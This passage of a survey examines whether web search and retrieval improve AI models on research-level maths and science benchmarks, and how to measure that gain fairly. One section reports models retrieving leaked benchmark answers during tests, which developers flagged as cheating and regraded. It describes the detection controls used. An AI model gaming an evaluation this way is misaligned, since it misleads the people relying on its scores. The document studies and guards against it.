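GPT-5.2 correctly stated what the proof needed, then returned a real theorem about q(G) under similar assumptions, supported by the source it had opened. But that theorem guarantees only a dense piece whose parts have about log n points each. For triangles, the piece is three sets of that size, with every point joined to all the points in the other two sets, so it contains about (log n)³ triangles. With 1,000 points, ignoring constants, that is about 330 triangles, while the proof needs a number on the scale of n³,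 or a billion. Claude and Kimi found the theorem that gives the larger count.

To fill a gap in a proof about a heat equation, the models needed a theorem that no control can steer the system to zero, however much time is allowed, for any value of a parameter α in [0, 1). Four models opened the same source, but only DeepSeek extracted a theorem that covers all of this. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok returned true statements that did not fill the gap because they concerned another equation, another domain or a limited time.

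### What the test implies for agents that keep searching

The models had one query and one opened source per gap, far less than a real agent gets. Some failures had little to do with applying a theorem. On a gap in algebra, six of the seven queries named both the mathematician who proved the needed theorem and the groups it concerns, but Google Scholar didn't return a source that any model chose to open. An agent could have searched again with other words or used a theorem index such as the one by Alexander and colleagues. Models have also improved. *From Solvers to Research* reports that in a test from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and a system called ProofCouncil passed nine. So 7.0% is probably well below what current agents could reach.

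Even when the models had the author's source, the best score was only 12.7%. They still had to find the right statement in a long paper and check it against the proof, and more searching wouldn't make that easier.

This comparison is rough, because the researchers could obtain the author's source for only 71 gaps, about a third of the total. Nine successes out of 71 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 22%, and these gaps may be easier or harder than the rest.

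The model that judged the answers seems fairly reliable on this task. One person checked 175 outputs and agreed with the judge on 98.1% of the 155 that had a clear verdict. But the judge could compare each answer with the theorem the original author used, which a working agent can't do.

A bigger worry is that in three of the successful cases the researchers describe in detail, the chosen source has the same title as the paper the gap came from. The rules allow this only if the source states or proves the needed result independently of the step in question. The person who checked the judge's verdicts rejected one case, because its theorem came from the original paper and wasn't the missing one, but accepted the other two. One of those two is the Brownian motion gap, which accounts for five of the 45 successes. If that gap should have been rejected, the models were even worse at finding a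 theorem elsewhere than the table suggests.

### When supplied theorems get in the way

A theorem that doesn't apply can also keep the model from finding a solution it would otherwise have found. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FormalML* with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They extracted 4,937 small proof steps from machine learning theory, and 2,049 of them require a library theorem.

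For those steps, they gave each prover (a language model trained to write Lean proofs) a list of 10 or 20 theorems. The list mixed the theorems the proof needs with others drawn at random. The table gives the percentage of steps that each prover completed in at least one of 32 attempts:

| Prover | No theorems supplied | 10 supplied | 20 supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proof only | 58.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
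| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, reasoning first | 37.9 | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| STP | 57.7 | 56.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 49.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 51.3 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Leanabell-Prover | 50.4 | 50.9 | 50.3 |
| Kimina-Prover | 39.6 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Goedel-Prover | 39.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 |

Across both sets of results, including the one with 16 attempts, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +10.9 points. Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2 clearly gained, and it gained less with 20 theorems than with 10. The other provers changed little or got slightly worse, even though the lists were built to include what the proof needed.

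Yang and colleagues print one case in which STP solved a step without the list and failed with it. The step starts from the known bound

|μ·Σ|yᵢ| − μ·Σ|xᵢ|| ≤ ε

and asks for a proof that

|μ·Σ(|yᵢ| − |xᵢ|)| ≤ ε

The two left-hand sides are equal because multiplication by μ distributes over subtraction. Without the list of eleven theorems, STP gave a short, correct proof. With the list, it did not take the easy route but tried to derive the bound again from the distance between x and y, and it claimed an equality where the assumptions give only an inequality.

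One of the eleven theorems has the form the step needs, a × (b − c) = a × b − a × c, but it is stated for ordinals, a kind of number that extends counting past infinity. The step is about real numbers, and none of the other ten theorems gives the rule for them.

The researchers picked this single example, and a prover's attempts vary by chance. STP's overall loss was only 1.3 to 1.7 points in 32 attempts, and Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of such lists in its training. The provers are also small models from 2024 and 2025.

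The risk is probably higher for an agent that searches than these averages suggest. Random theorems are usually easy to dismiss, while a search returns theorems on the same subject as the problem. Lean also rejects misapplied theorems, so the worst outcome here is a failed proof. In an ordinary written solution, the same mistake can go unnoticed and lead to a wrong answer.

### Claims that have no source to check

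A model may also rely on a theorem without looking it up or citing it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, looked for this in eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. The three came from *First Proof*, for which Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) collected ten questions from their own work and kept the answers unpublished until after the test.

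All eight proofs were wrong. An automatic check found 16 of the model's 22 cited works on arXiv and left six unresolved. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee couldn't confirm that any citation was invented. But every proof depended on at least one important claim that the model neither proved nor supported with a suitable source.

One question concerns a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions. It asks whether shifting every field by a fixed function gives an equivalent distribution, meaning one in which the same events have probability zero. The correct answer is no. In one run, the model wrote that the original distribution is equivalent to a simpler Gaussian one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the proof followed correctly from it.

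On another question, the model applied a real theorem to a case it doesn't cover. The theorem is about a certain integral, but the integral in the question had an extra "twist", which the proof treated as if it made no difference.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee argue that retrieval could stop a model from inventing citations but does nothing about unsupported claims, because a model can make them without citing anything. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from eight proofs by one fairly weak model, and one person decided which claims were unsupported. None of the runs used search, so the study didn't test the effect of retrieval. The automatic citation check was also loose enough to match one work to an unrelated paper on gravitational waves.

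The argument seems right for an agent that searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, because a model that presents a claim as a fundamental result hasn't detected a gap there. It is weaker for an agent that looks up every important claim, which could have found in a source that the equivalence fails in three dimensions.

Spotting these claims automatically is hard as well. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee wrote a program that looks for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and has a model judge whether the sentence hides an important claim. It caught a problem in four of the eight proofs but missed the proof with the twisted integral, which used none of these phrases. They think comparing the conditions of each named theorem with the problem would have caught the problems in three of the four proofs it missed.

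### Checking every use of a theorem

In the proof checker from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model first rewrites the proof as small modules, each stating its premises, conclusion and argument in plain language. The model then checks the modules one at a time. Whenever one module uses another's conclusion, the model must confirm that the proof has already established the other module's premises.

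For the coin, one module might contain the premises "the tosses are independent" and "heads has probability ½" and the conclusion "the average wait for HTH is 10 tosses". A later module that uses this conclusion would have to show that heads has probability ½. In the problem, the probability is 0.6, so the check fails.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs for *First Proof*'s later set of problems, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Expert referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. The researchers told the checker to make sure that each proof used its cited results correctly, and let it search the web for definitions. In one run it found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the same model reading the whole proof with similar instructions. About 77% of the checker's complaints were correct, compared with 76% for the model reading the whole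 proof. The gain was only about three errors, but the method also did better on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake.

A model is a poor checker of its own proofs. *QED* (2026) reports that a model checking its own proof in the same session tends to accept it even when it contains errors. Starting a new session helped, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws, so the QED team moved to a more independent checker. An agent that has spent a long time searching for a theorem is in a similar position when it decides whether the theorem applies to the problem.

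Other models aren't reliable checkers either. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models judge 888 proofs that experts had already marked. The models rejected 38% to 74% of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 was among the strictest, but it also rejected about 21% of the correct proofs, usually over minor omissions or notation.

The results for misapplied theorems are somewhat encouraging. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, 94 of its 245 attempts failed, 12 of them because of an unsupported premise or a misapplied theorem. When it judged other proofs, it wrongly accepted 112, only one of which had an error of this type. Such errors may be easier to notice than gaps in the reasoning, or the 888 proofs may contain few of them. The problems also came from courses, textbooks and exams, which seldom require an obscure theorem from a paper.

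An imperfect checker causes the most trouble for an agent that keeps searching until the checker accepts a theorem. Suppose 13% of the theorems it finds are usable, as in *Re²Math*, and the checker is as accurate as GPT-5.5 was on whole proofs, accepting 79% of the usable theorems and rejecting 73% of the unusable ones. Out of 100 theorems, it accepts about 10 usable ones and 23 unusable ones. The agent will almost always end up with an accepted theorem, but about 70% of the time that theorem will be unusable. If the checker rejected 95% of the unusable theorems, this would fall to about 30%.

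## Measuring how much search adds on expert questions

An agent can word a query badly, miss the right passage, lose a condition or misapply a theorem. To see what search is worth after all of that, an experimenter can count how many more questions the model answers correctly with search than without it. The gain from search is

gain = accuracy with search − accuracy without search

for the same model on the same questions. The subtraction is easy, but most published pairs of scores differ in more than the search.

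### A fair comparison

On the question about the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, a model without tools might apply the fair-coin rule and answer 10. With tools, it might write a short program that simulates a million runs and answer 8.6. The model would have improved without opening a web page, but a table with the columns "no tools" and "with tools" would make the improvement look like a result of search.

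Separating search from code takes four runs:

| | Search off | Search on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code off | A | B |
| Code on | C | D |

B − A is the gain from search for a model that can't run programs, and D − C is the gain for one that can. The two can differ a lot. For the coin, code makes the theorem unnecessary, so D − C would be smaller than B − A. For a theorem that ends in a hard numerical calculation, D − C could be larger, because the model can only use the theorem if it can compute. Developers usually publish D − A, which combines the gains from search and from running programs. An experimenter who can do only two runs should probably choose C and D, since working scientists have computers.

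Several other things have to stay the same as well:

| What the experimenter should do | What goes wrong otherwise | Effect on the measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the same model version and the same questions | Differences between models or question sets look like an effect of search | Either way |
| Give both runs the same total budget of tokens | The run with search may win because it worked longer | Usually too large |
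| Treat refusals and missing answers alike | One run gets credit or blame for questions it never answered | Either way |
| Block pages that contain the benchmark's answers | The model copies answers | Too large |
| Use questions that the training data doesn't contain | The model already knows some answers without searching | Usually too small |

Search-o1's gain of 11 questions on GPQA does not follow the rule on missing answers, because when a run with search produced no answer, the answer from the run without search was used instead.

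The experimenter should also keep the result for each question instead of only the totals. If search fixes f answers and spoils s answers out of n, then

gain = (f − s)/n, with standard error √[f + s − (f − s)²/n] / n

If search fixed 120 answers and spoiled 100, distractors may be causing many errors, and better filtering could help a great deal. Some answers also change by chance between identical runs, so the experimenter can run the no-search condition twice and compare the number that change with the numbers search fixed and spoiled.

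### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Developers publish scores both with and without tools mainly on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions that Phan and colleagues introduced. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to its system card, the document in which Anthropic reports the model's test results. The gain of 7.9 points is about 198 questions, or a net 18% of the 1,080 that the model missed without tools.

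The same card lists pairs for three other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 later lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published scores, quotes a pair from DeepSeek's own model card. For Claude Mythos 5, a reader listed figures from Anthropic's system card in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. The last two columns are calculated from the scores:

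| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Net share of missed questions recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |

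Chance doesn't explain gains of this size on 2,500 questions. Even if tools had corrected 298 of Mythos Preview's wrong answers and made 100 of its right answers wrong, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, a tenth of the gain.

The differences between models are harder to explain. Without tools, DeepSeek's model and Gemini 3.1 Pro score less than two points apart, but tools added 17.3 points to DeepSeek's score and 7.0 to Gemini's. DeepSeek's model may search better, have had better tools, or have found more leaked answers. The model card doesn't describe the tools, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these explanations is right.

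Anthropic's scores with tools have hardly changed from one model to the next, but Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools, so the gain from tools shrank. This would be expected if newer models have learned some of the material that older ones had to look up, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

For the newest models, the gain from search often can't be calculated. OpenAI published HLE scores with tools for GPT-6 Astra (57.2%), Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%), Claude Fable 5 (63.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (63.6%), but none without tools. Each score is also the model's best across effort settings, so it is not directly comparable to a score from a single setting.

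Taking a missing score from someone else's test can give a misleading gain, as with Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of HLE's questions in an outside test and still scored 53%. If that test gave the model no tools, pairing it with OpenAI's 63.8% would suggest a gain of almost 11 points, twice that of Mythos 5. But the refusals cover 225 questions, more than Mythos Preview gained from all its tools. On the questions it answered, Fable 5 scored about 53/91, or 58%, close to Mythos 5's 59.0%. According to the Hacker News reader, the two are the same underlying model, with tighter safety restrictions on Fable 5. Most of the apparent extra gain would then come from refusals.

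Earlier studies of search relied on GPQA, which now leaves almost no room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on the benchmark's 198-question diamond set, so search could add at most eight correct answers.

### What the tools include

In the run with tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, call tools from inside a program and run code. It could also work for up to 3 million tokens, with a summary of its progress every 50,000 tokens. The 198 extra answers therefore reflect the combined effect of search, code and probably more time to work.

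Other results in the same system card suggest that code alone can raise scores. On LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, Mythos Preview scored 79.7% without tools and 89.0% with Python and an image-cropping tool. On CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers, its score rose from 86.1% to 93.2%. Neither test involved web search, but the gains of 9.3 and 7.1 points are about as large as the gain on HLE.

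About 14% of HLE's questions, or roughly 350, include an image. If code helped with those as much as it did on FigQA, it would add about 33 correct answers, a sixth of the 198. Code could also help with calculations in the other questions, but the published scores don't show how often it did.

Results on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, show that code tools help but leave the effect of search open. In the original tests (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the best model without tools, GPT-5, scored under 6%, and code tools raised that to around 10%. More recent scores from the Hacker News list are 28.6% for Mythos 5, 27.1% for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the list has only one score per model, so it can't be used to compare results with and without search.

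### Answers that are already online

A model with search can also find copies of HLE questions and answers on the web. This contamination affects only the run with search, so it makes the gain from search look larger.

When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on HLE, it blocked known sites that discuss the benchmark, both in the search results and when the model tried to open a page directly. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged those in which Mythos Preview seemed to have retrieved an answer from an HLE-specific source. Anthropic regraded the confirmed cases as incorrect.

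These controls can miss cases because a blocklist only covers known pages and a reviewing model overlooks things. After Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score, an improved check found three cases of cheating that the first check had missed. Three questions out of 2,500 are 0.12 points, so the score only moved from 53.1% to 53.0%. The card's correction doesn't give the number of cases the first check caught.

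Regrading leaked answers as wrong can understate a model's score, because the model might have solved those questions anyway. Anthropic's corrections to its scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, give a small example. The improved check flagged 11 answers by a team of agents. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have removed eight answers that the agents could find without the leaks. For HLE, rerunning the flagged questions with the leaks blocked would be fairer than marking them wrong, though it costs more.

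In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that search agents retrieved the benchmarks' own answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3% of the questions in HLE, GPQA and a set of short factual questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. On HLE, 3% is 75 questions. If the drop was 15 percentage points, about 11 correct answers depended on the leak. That is less than half a point on the full benchmark, which is small next to gains from search of 5 to 17 points. But the study covered agents from 2025 and one major source of leaks, and newer agents search longer and open more pages.

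Contaminated training data lowers the measured benefit of search, because a model that has already seen an answer in training gets the question right without searching. To estimate this effect for BrowseComp, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview with no tools and no reasoning, and the model scored 24.0%. Some of its answers were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic also looked at only the short ones, of which 15.1% were correct. It considers that a better upper limit on memorised answers. A test like this takes little compute, and it would be useful to have one for HLE.

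### When the official answer is wrong

Some of HLE's answers are also wrong. In 2025, the nonprofit research lab FutureHouse estimated that published papers contradict about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. HLE's organisers then had experts review a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Both figures are larger than most of the gains from tools.

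The organisers kept only questions that several leading models failed, which probably made this worse. If the contributor's answer is wrong and the models are right, the question looks very hard and passes the filter.

Wrong official answers can distort the measured gain from search in several ways. If the official answer to the biased-coin question were 10, a model without search that misapplied the fair-coin rule would be marked right, as would a model that copied the 10 from a leaked page. A model that searched, found the general theorem and worked out 8.6 would be marked wrong, and the experimenter would record that search had spoiled a correct answer. In most cases, though, the model without search probably also fails to match a wrong official answer, so finding the true answer doesn't raise the score and the measured gain is too small.

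These errors might also help explain why scores with tools have stalled at around 65%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that human experts score about 90% in their own fields, which would leave plenty of room for improvement. But the 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the errors in biology and chemistry, where an expert's correct answer would often differ from the official one.

Checking the reference solutions can change a result noticeably, even on a small benchmark. When Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 physics problems, they first marked several of its correct answers wrong. The experts who had contributed those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them.

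### Unpublished physics problems

Those 50 problems come from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which has the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of search. They are research calculations in theoretical physics that would each take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were unpublished at the time of the test, so a search couldn't find them.

However, a search could find the methods. Many contributors adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers, changing it enough that the published answer was no help. A solver would have to find or remember the paper, understand its method and adapt it, so these questions are a good test of whether search supplies a theory.

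The researchers ran five agents on all 50 problems under two conditions. In one, an agent could search the web and run scripts on its computer. In the other, it could still run scripts, but the researchers cut off its access to the web. This is the D − C comparison, with code available in both runs. The table gives the number of problems each agent solved:

| Agent | Search and scripts | Scripts only | Gain from search |
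| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | +2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | −5 |

Across all five agents, search added three correct answers in 250 attempts, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per condition and consider the differences well within the statistical uncertainty.

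GPT-6 Astra's result is the easiest to interpret because the model solved three more problems with search and still solved all those it had solved without it. If search made no difference and each changed result were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction 2 × (½)³ = 25% of the time. Without search, the model had wrongly rejected two of those three problems as impossible to solve.

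GLM's loss comes largely from a group of linked problems about the electronic structure of materials. In the run with search, the model made a sign error early and carried it through the rest. The loss looks more like bad luck than harm from search. The other four agents together got eight more correct answers in 200 attempts with search, a gain of 4 percentage points.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Strong models might also derive some formulas from scratch, but they seem more likely to have relied on memory for at least one problem, whose notation a person could not understand without reading the background paper. Some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some data leaked.

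The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. One problem asks for the Page time of a certain black hole, a quantity used to study how black holes release information. The relevant paper treats a similar case in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. With search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek made the more basic mistake of calculating lengths instead of areas.

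So search seems to have moved Gemini and GLM from the wrong kind of calculation to the right kind, but with the wrong number of dimensions. Both calculations give wrong answers, so scoring only final answers shows zero gain from search for either agent on this problem. Search could help the models find the paper, but they had to adapt the formulas themselves.

On another problem, search led Claude Opus 5.5 to make a mistake it had avoided without search. The agent found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting data, although the problem specified different data. Opus solved a third problem without search, but with search it kept reaching its output limit and gave no valid answer. Search therefore affected Opus's results on individual problems, even though its total was 46 both with and without search.

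Search could also save work without raising the score. The cost of running Opus on the 50 problems fell from about $275 without search to $240 with it. Astra's cost rose from $95 to $116, and it gave the three extra answers. With only one run each, these differences could also be due to chance.

This benchmark will be limited in what it can show in future. With search, Astra missed only one problem, which no agent solved, so there is almost no room left to measure a gain for the strongest models. One of the solutions has also been published since the test, and others probably will be.

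These pass rates are much higher than those on CritPt, although Chandra and colleagues judge their own problems to be more advanced on average. They cite recent work suggesting that some physics benchmarks grade answers inaccurately. If CritPt is one of them, its low scores are a less reliable measure of the models' ability than they seem.

### A graph of papers

FrontierScience-Research is a set of research questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A grader uses a rubric to give credit for the claims, evidence and reasoning steps a good answer should contain. In *Agents-K1*, Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested two models on it with and without access to scientific papers.

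Their system doesn't search plain pages. It first converts papers into a graph, a network whose points stand for papers, pieces of evidence and scientific concepts, with links showing which evidence comes from which paper and which concept it concerns. When the model gets a question, the system finds relevant points in the graph, ranks the evidence and gives it to the model. The table shows the scores in percent:

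| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3, no papers | 0.0 | 18.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3 with Agents-K1 | 13.8 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.2, no papers | 9.0 | 33.7 | 32.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with Agents-K1 | 46.7 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 39.4 |

These are some of the largest gains from retrieval on any expert benchmark. GPT-5.2 gained 14.2 points overall, but almost 90% of that came from physics, and its chemistry and biology scores rose by only 2 to 3 points. Gemini 3 gained most in biology. If the papers supplied knowledge that current models generally lack, the two models would probably have made their largest gains in the same subjects.

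The main reservation is that the researchers built a small graph for this test instead of using their full collection of 2.46 million papers. They were guided by the topics and keywords of the benchmark's questions, and for each question they looked for papers with direct or indirect evidence. Because the collection was already narrowed to what the test needed, the result lies somewhere between an ordinary search and an oracle test, where the experimenter supplies the right document.

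The comparison also has no run in which the same model used an ordinary web search, so it can't show that arranging the papers in a graph helps, only that well-chosen papers do.

A second test in the same paper, on earth science questions, uses a collection that favors retrieval even more. Cao and colleagues collected the 7,219 papers cited by 114 review articles, then wrote the test questions from those reviews and used the reviews as reference answers. The collection therefore contained the likely sources for every question.

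On the harder research questions, GPT-5.2's answers were right 58.8% of the time without the graph and 69.7% with it. The share with correct reasoning rose from 41.8% to 66.3%. GPT-5.2 also judged all the answers, including its own. Reasoning may have improved more because the papers helped the model justify conclusions it could often guess, or because the judge gave higher scores to explanations worded like the reviews.

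### Changing the retriever while the model stays the same

Another way to measure search is to keep the model fixed and change only the retriever. In the AgentIR tests on web questions, changing the retriever nearly doubled the same agent's accuracy. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on physics competition problems.

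The PhoPile benchmark has 390 physics competition problems from 2019 to 2021. The retriever searches 2,662 older competition problems with their solutions and gives the model the two best matches. This imitates how students prepare for a competition by working through past papers, since the same physics returns every few years. The model therefore gets worked examples of a theory and has to recognize that the same theory applies to the new problem.

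GPT-4 graded each solution from 0 to 10, and a problem counts as passed only with a 10. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model passed without retrieval, with BM25 and with three trained retrievers:

| Model | No retrieval | Emb-cos | BM25 | Dragon+ | Contriever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 17.2 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
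| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 10.5 | 5.4 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did slightly worse with every retriever than without one. Llama 3's pass rate nearly doubled with BM25 but fell by half with Emb-cos. No retriever was best for every model, so any gain from search depends on the combination of model and retriever.

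The largest gain, for Gemini Pro with Contriever, warrants some caution. The pass rate rose from 17.2% to 30.5%, but the average grade fell slightly, from 5.30 to 5.19 out of 10. Gemini Pro also did not improve with any of the other three retrievers. Elsewhere, the same table lists an average grade of 43.21 out of 10, so it contains at least one error, and the gain with Contriever might be another.

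The grader is another source of noise. Three experienced competition trainers graded the same solutions, and GPT-4's grade matched their average on only 37% of them and was within two points on 73%. Since a pass requires a full 10, small disagreements can move the pass rate by more than the 1 or 2 percentage points that separate most of GPT-4's results.

For problems with images, the researchers also tried retrievers that compare pictures along with text. The vision model GPT-4V passed 21.8% of these problems without retrieval, 7.7% with BM25 and 30.1% with a picture-based retriever called CLIP. The scores without retrieval and with CLIP may well be from different subsets of the problems, in which case the difference between them doesn't measure how much CLIP helps. To two decimals, the score without retrieval is 21.79%, which is 17 out of 78, and the score with CLIP is 30.10%, which is 31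 out of 103. Neither percentage can come from the other's total or from the 123 image problems that the paper describes.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to limit the harm from bad examples by having GPT-4 choose between two answers to each problem, one written with retrieval and one without. This raised its pass rate from 26.4% without retrieval to between 27.0% and 28.5%, depending on the retriever. But the 26.4% comes from only one attempt at each problem. A fair baseline would let GPT-4 choose between two of its own answers written without retrieval, and that might do just as well.

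The results for the small models have a similar problem. The researchers trained four of them on the 2,662 older problems. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 1.5% to between 20.9% and 25.3%, and the other three improved about as much. The columns compare results without and with retrieval, but the researchers attribute the improvement to the training. If both changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from retrieving old problems and how much from training on them.

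Zheng and colleagues give three reasons why retrieved examples often hurt performance. First, general-purpose retrievers look for problems with similar wording, but a useful example is one that needs the same theorem. Second, some retrieved solutions only give guidance, so the model gave guidance too and never reached a final answer. Third, models used conditions from the retrieved problem as if they belonged to the new one, despite explicit instructions not to.

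## Telling a search failure from a reasoning failure

An agent that gains nothing from search may have failed to find the right page, or it may have found the page and misused it. Better queries help only in the first case, but the total score is the same either way.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, separate the two cases by writing accuracy as a product:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used correctly | retrieved)

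Suppose an agent retrieves the needed text for 80% of questions and uses it correctly in 60% of those cases. It gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% right. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 60%, while perfect use of what it already retrieves would raise it to 80%. Its developers should probably work on how the model uses retrieved text rather than on the search engine.

### Answers that don't depend on the search

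The product leaves out questions that a model answers correctly without the needed text. Adding them gives

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(correct | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(correct | not retrieved)

For obscure facts the last term is close to zero. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the web questions Chen and colleagues used to test AgentIR. Human annotators had marked the documents that are sufficient to work out each answer. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved such a document and others didn't, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

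Scientific questions are different because a model often has its own method for solving them. QwQ answered 58% of GPQA's diamond set correctly without search, and a solver can work out the 8.6 tosses for the biased coin from three equations without seeing the general theorem. If that solver also retrieves the theorem, the shorter formula attributes the answer to the theorem even though the answer didn't depend on it.

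Both formulas also hide the answers that documents spoil. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested small models on factual questions, first without documents and then with a passage that contained the answer. The model with 7 billion parameters knew 18.5% of the answers by itself. With the passage, it got 14.6% of the other questions right but kept only 58.4% of its original right answers. The net effect was

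0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ +4.2 points

Scoring required an exact match, so some of the lost answers may only have changed their wording. But larger models lose answers too. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a test of real-life questions for models that read images, search fixed 33 errors of a 397-billion-parameter model and introduced 28 new ones on 252 questions. The net gain was 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.1, even though search changed the outcome of about a quarter of the questions.

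### Sorting errors by the search log

If someone has marked the right documents, a program can check whether any of them appeared in the agent's search results. Liu and colleagues call an error a retrieval gap if none appeared and a utilization gap if at least one did. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6–64.1% of the errors for five agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6.

Kimi answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, so its errors cover 30.8% of them, of which 14.8 points were retrieval gaps and 16.0 were utilization gaps. If all its right answers rested on a marked document, which nearly holds on these questions, then

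P(retrieved) ≈ 1 − 0.148 ≈ 0.85

P(used correctly | retrieved) ≈ 0.692 / 0.852 ≈ 0.81

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same, 68.6%, but most of its errors were retrieval gaps, so two agents with nearly equal accuracy can need different fixes. All six agents used the same retriever, yet the average share of marked documents each agent found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, which suggests that the difference came from their queries.

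An agent can also fail to open the right page even when it appears in the search results. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a run in which the results for a question about a mosque listed three of the four right pages. The agent instead opened a page on the largest mosques and named the wrong mosque.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that two agents had answered wrongly without documents and put the right page at the top of each agent's first search results. The agents often did not open it. The researchers then put a passage directly into the input. A decisive passage raised accuracy over a neutral one by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even with the decisive passage in its input, Nemotron searched until its budget ran out and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

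These tests used only about 25 questions per agent, so the sizes are rough. But a program that only checks whether the right page appeared in the results would count both the unopened pages and Nemotron's unfinished runs as reasoning failures.

Log checks are less reliable for theories. In *Re²Math*, the models found usable theorems outside the source that the original author cited, so checking only for that source would have counted almost all the successes as misses.

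### Handing the model the right text

In an oracle condition, with the right text already in the input, P(retrieved) is 1 and the model's accuracy estimates P(correct | retrieved). Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines this run with a run without documents and a run with ordinary retrieval:

share recovered = (accuracy with retrieval − accuracy without documents) / (accuracy with the right text − accuracy without documents)

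Suppose two systems both score 60% with retrieval and 90% when given the right text, but one scores 10% without documents and the other scores 50%. Retrieval gives the first system 50 of the 80 points it could gain from the right text, or 63%. It gives the second 10 of 40, or 25%. If we compared only their scores with retrieval, the two systems would look equally good.

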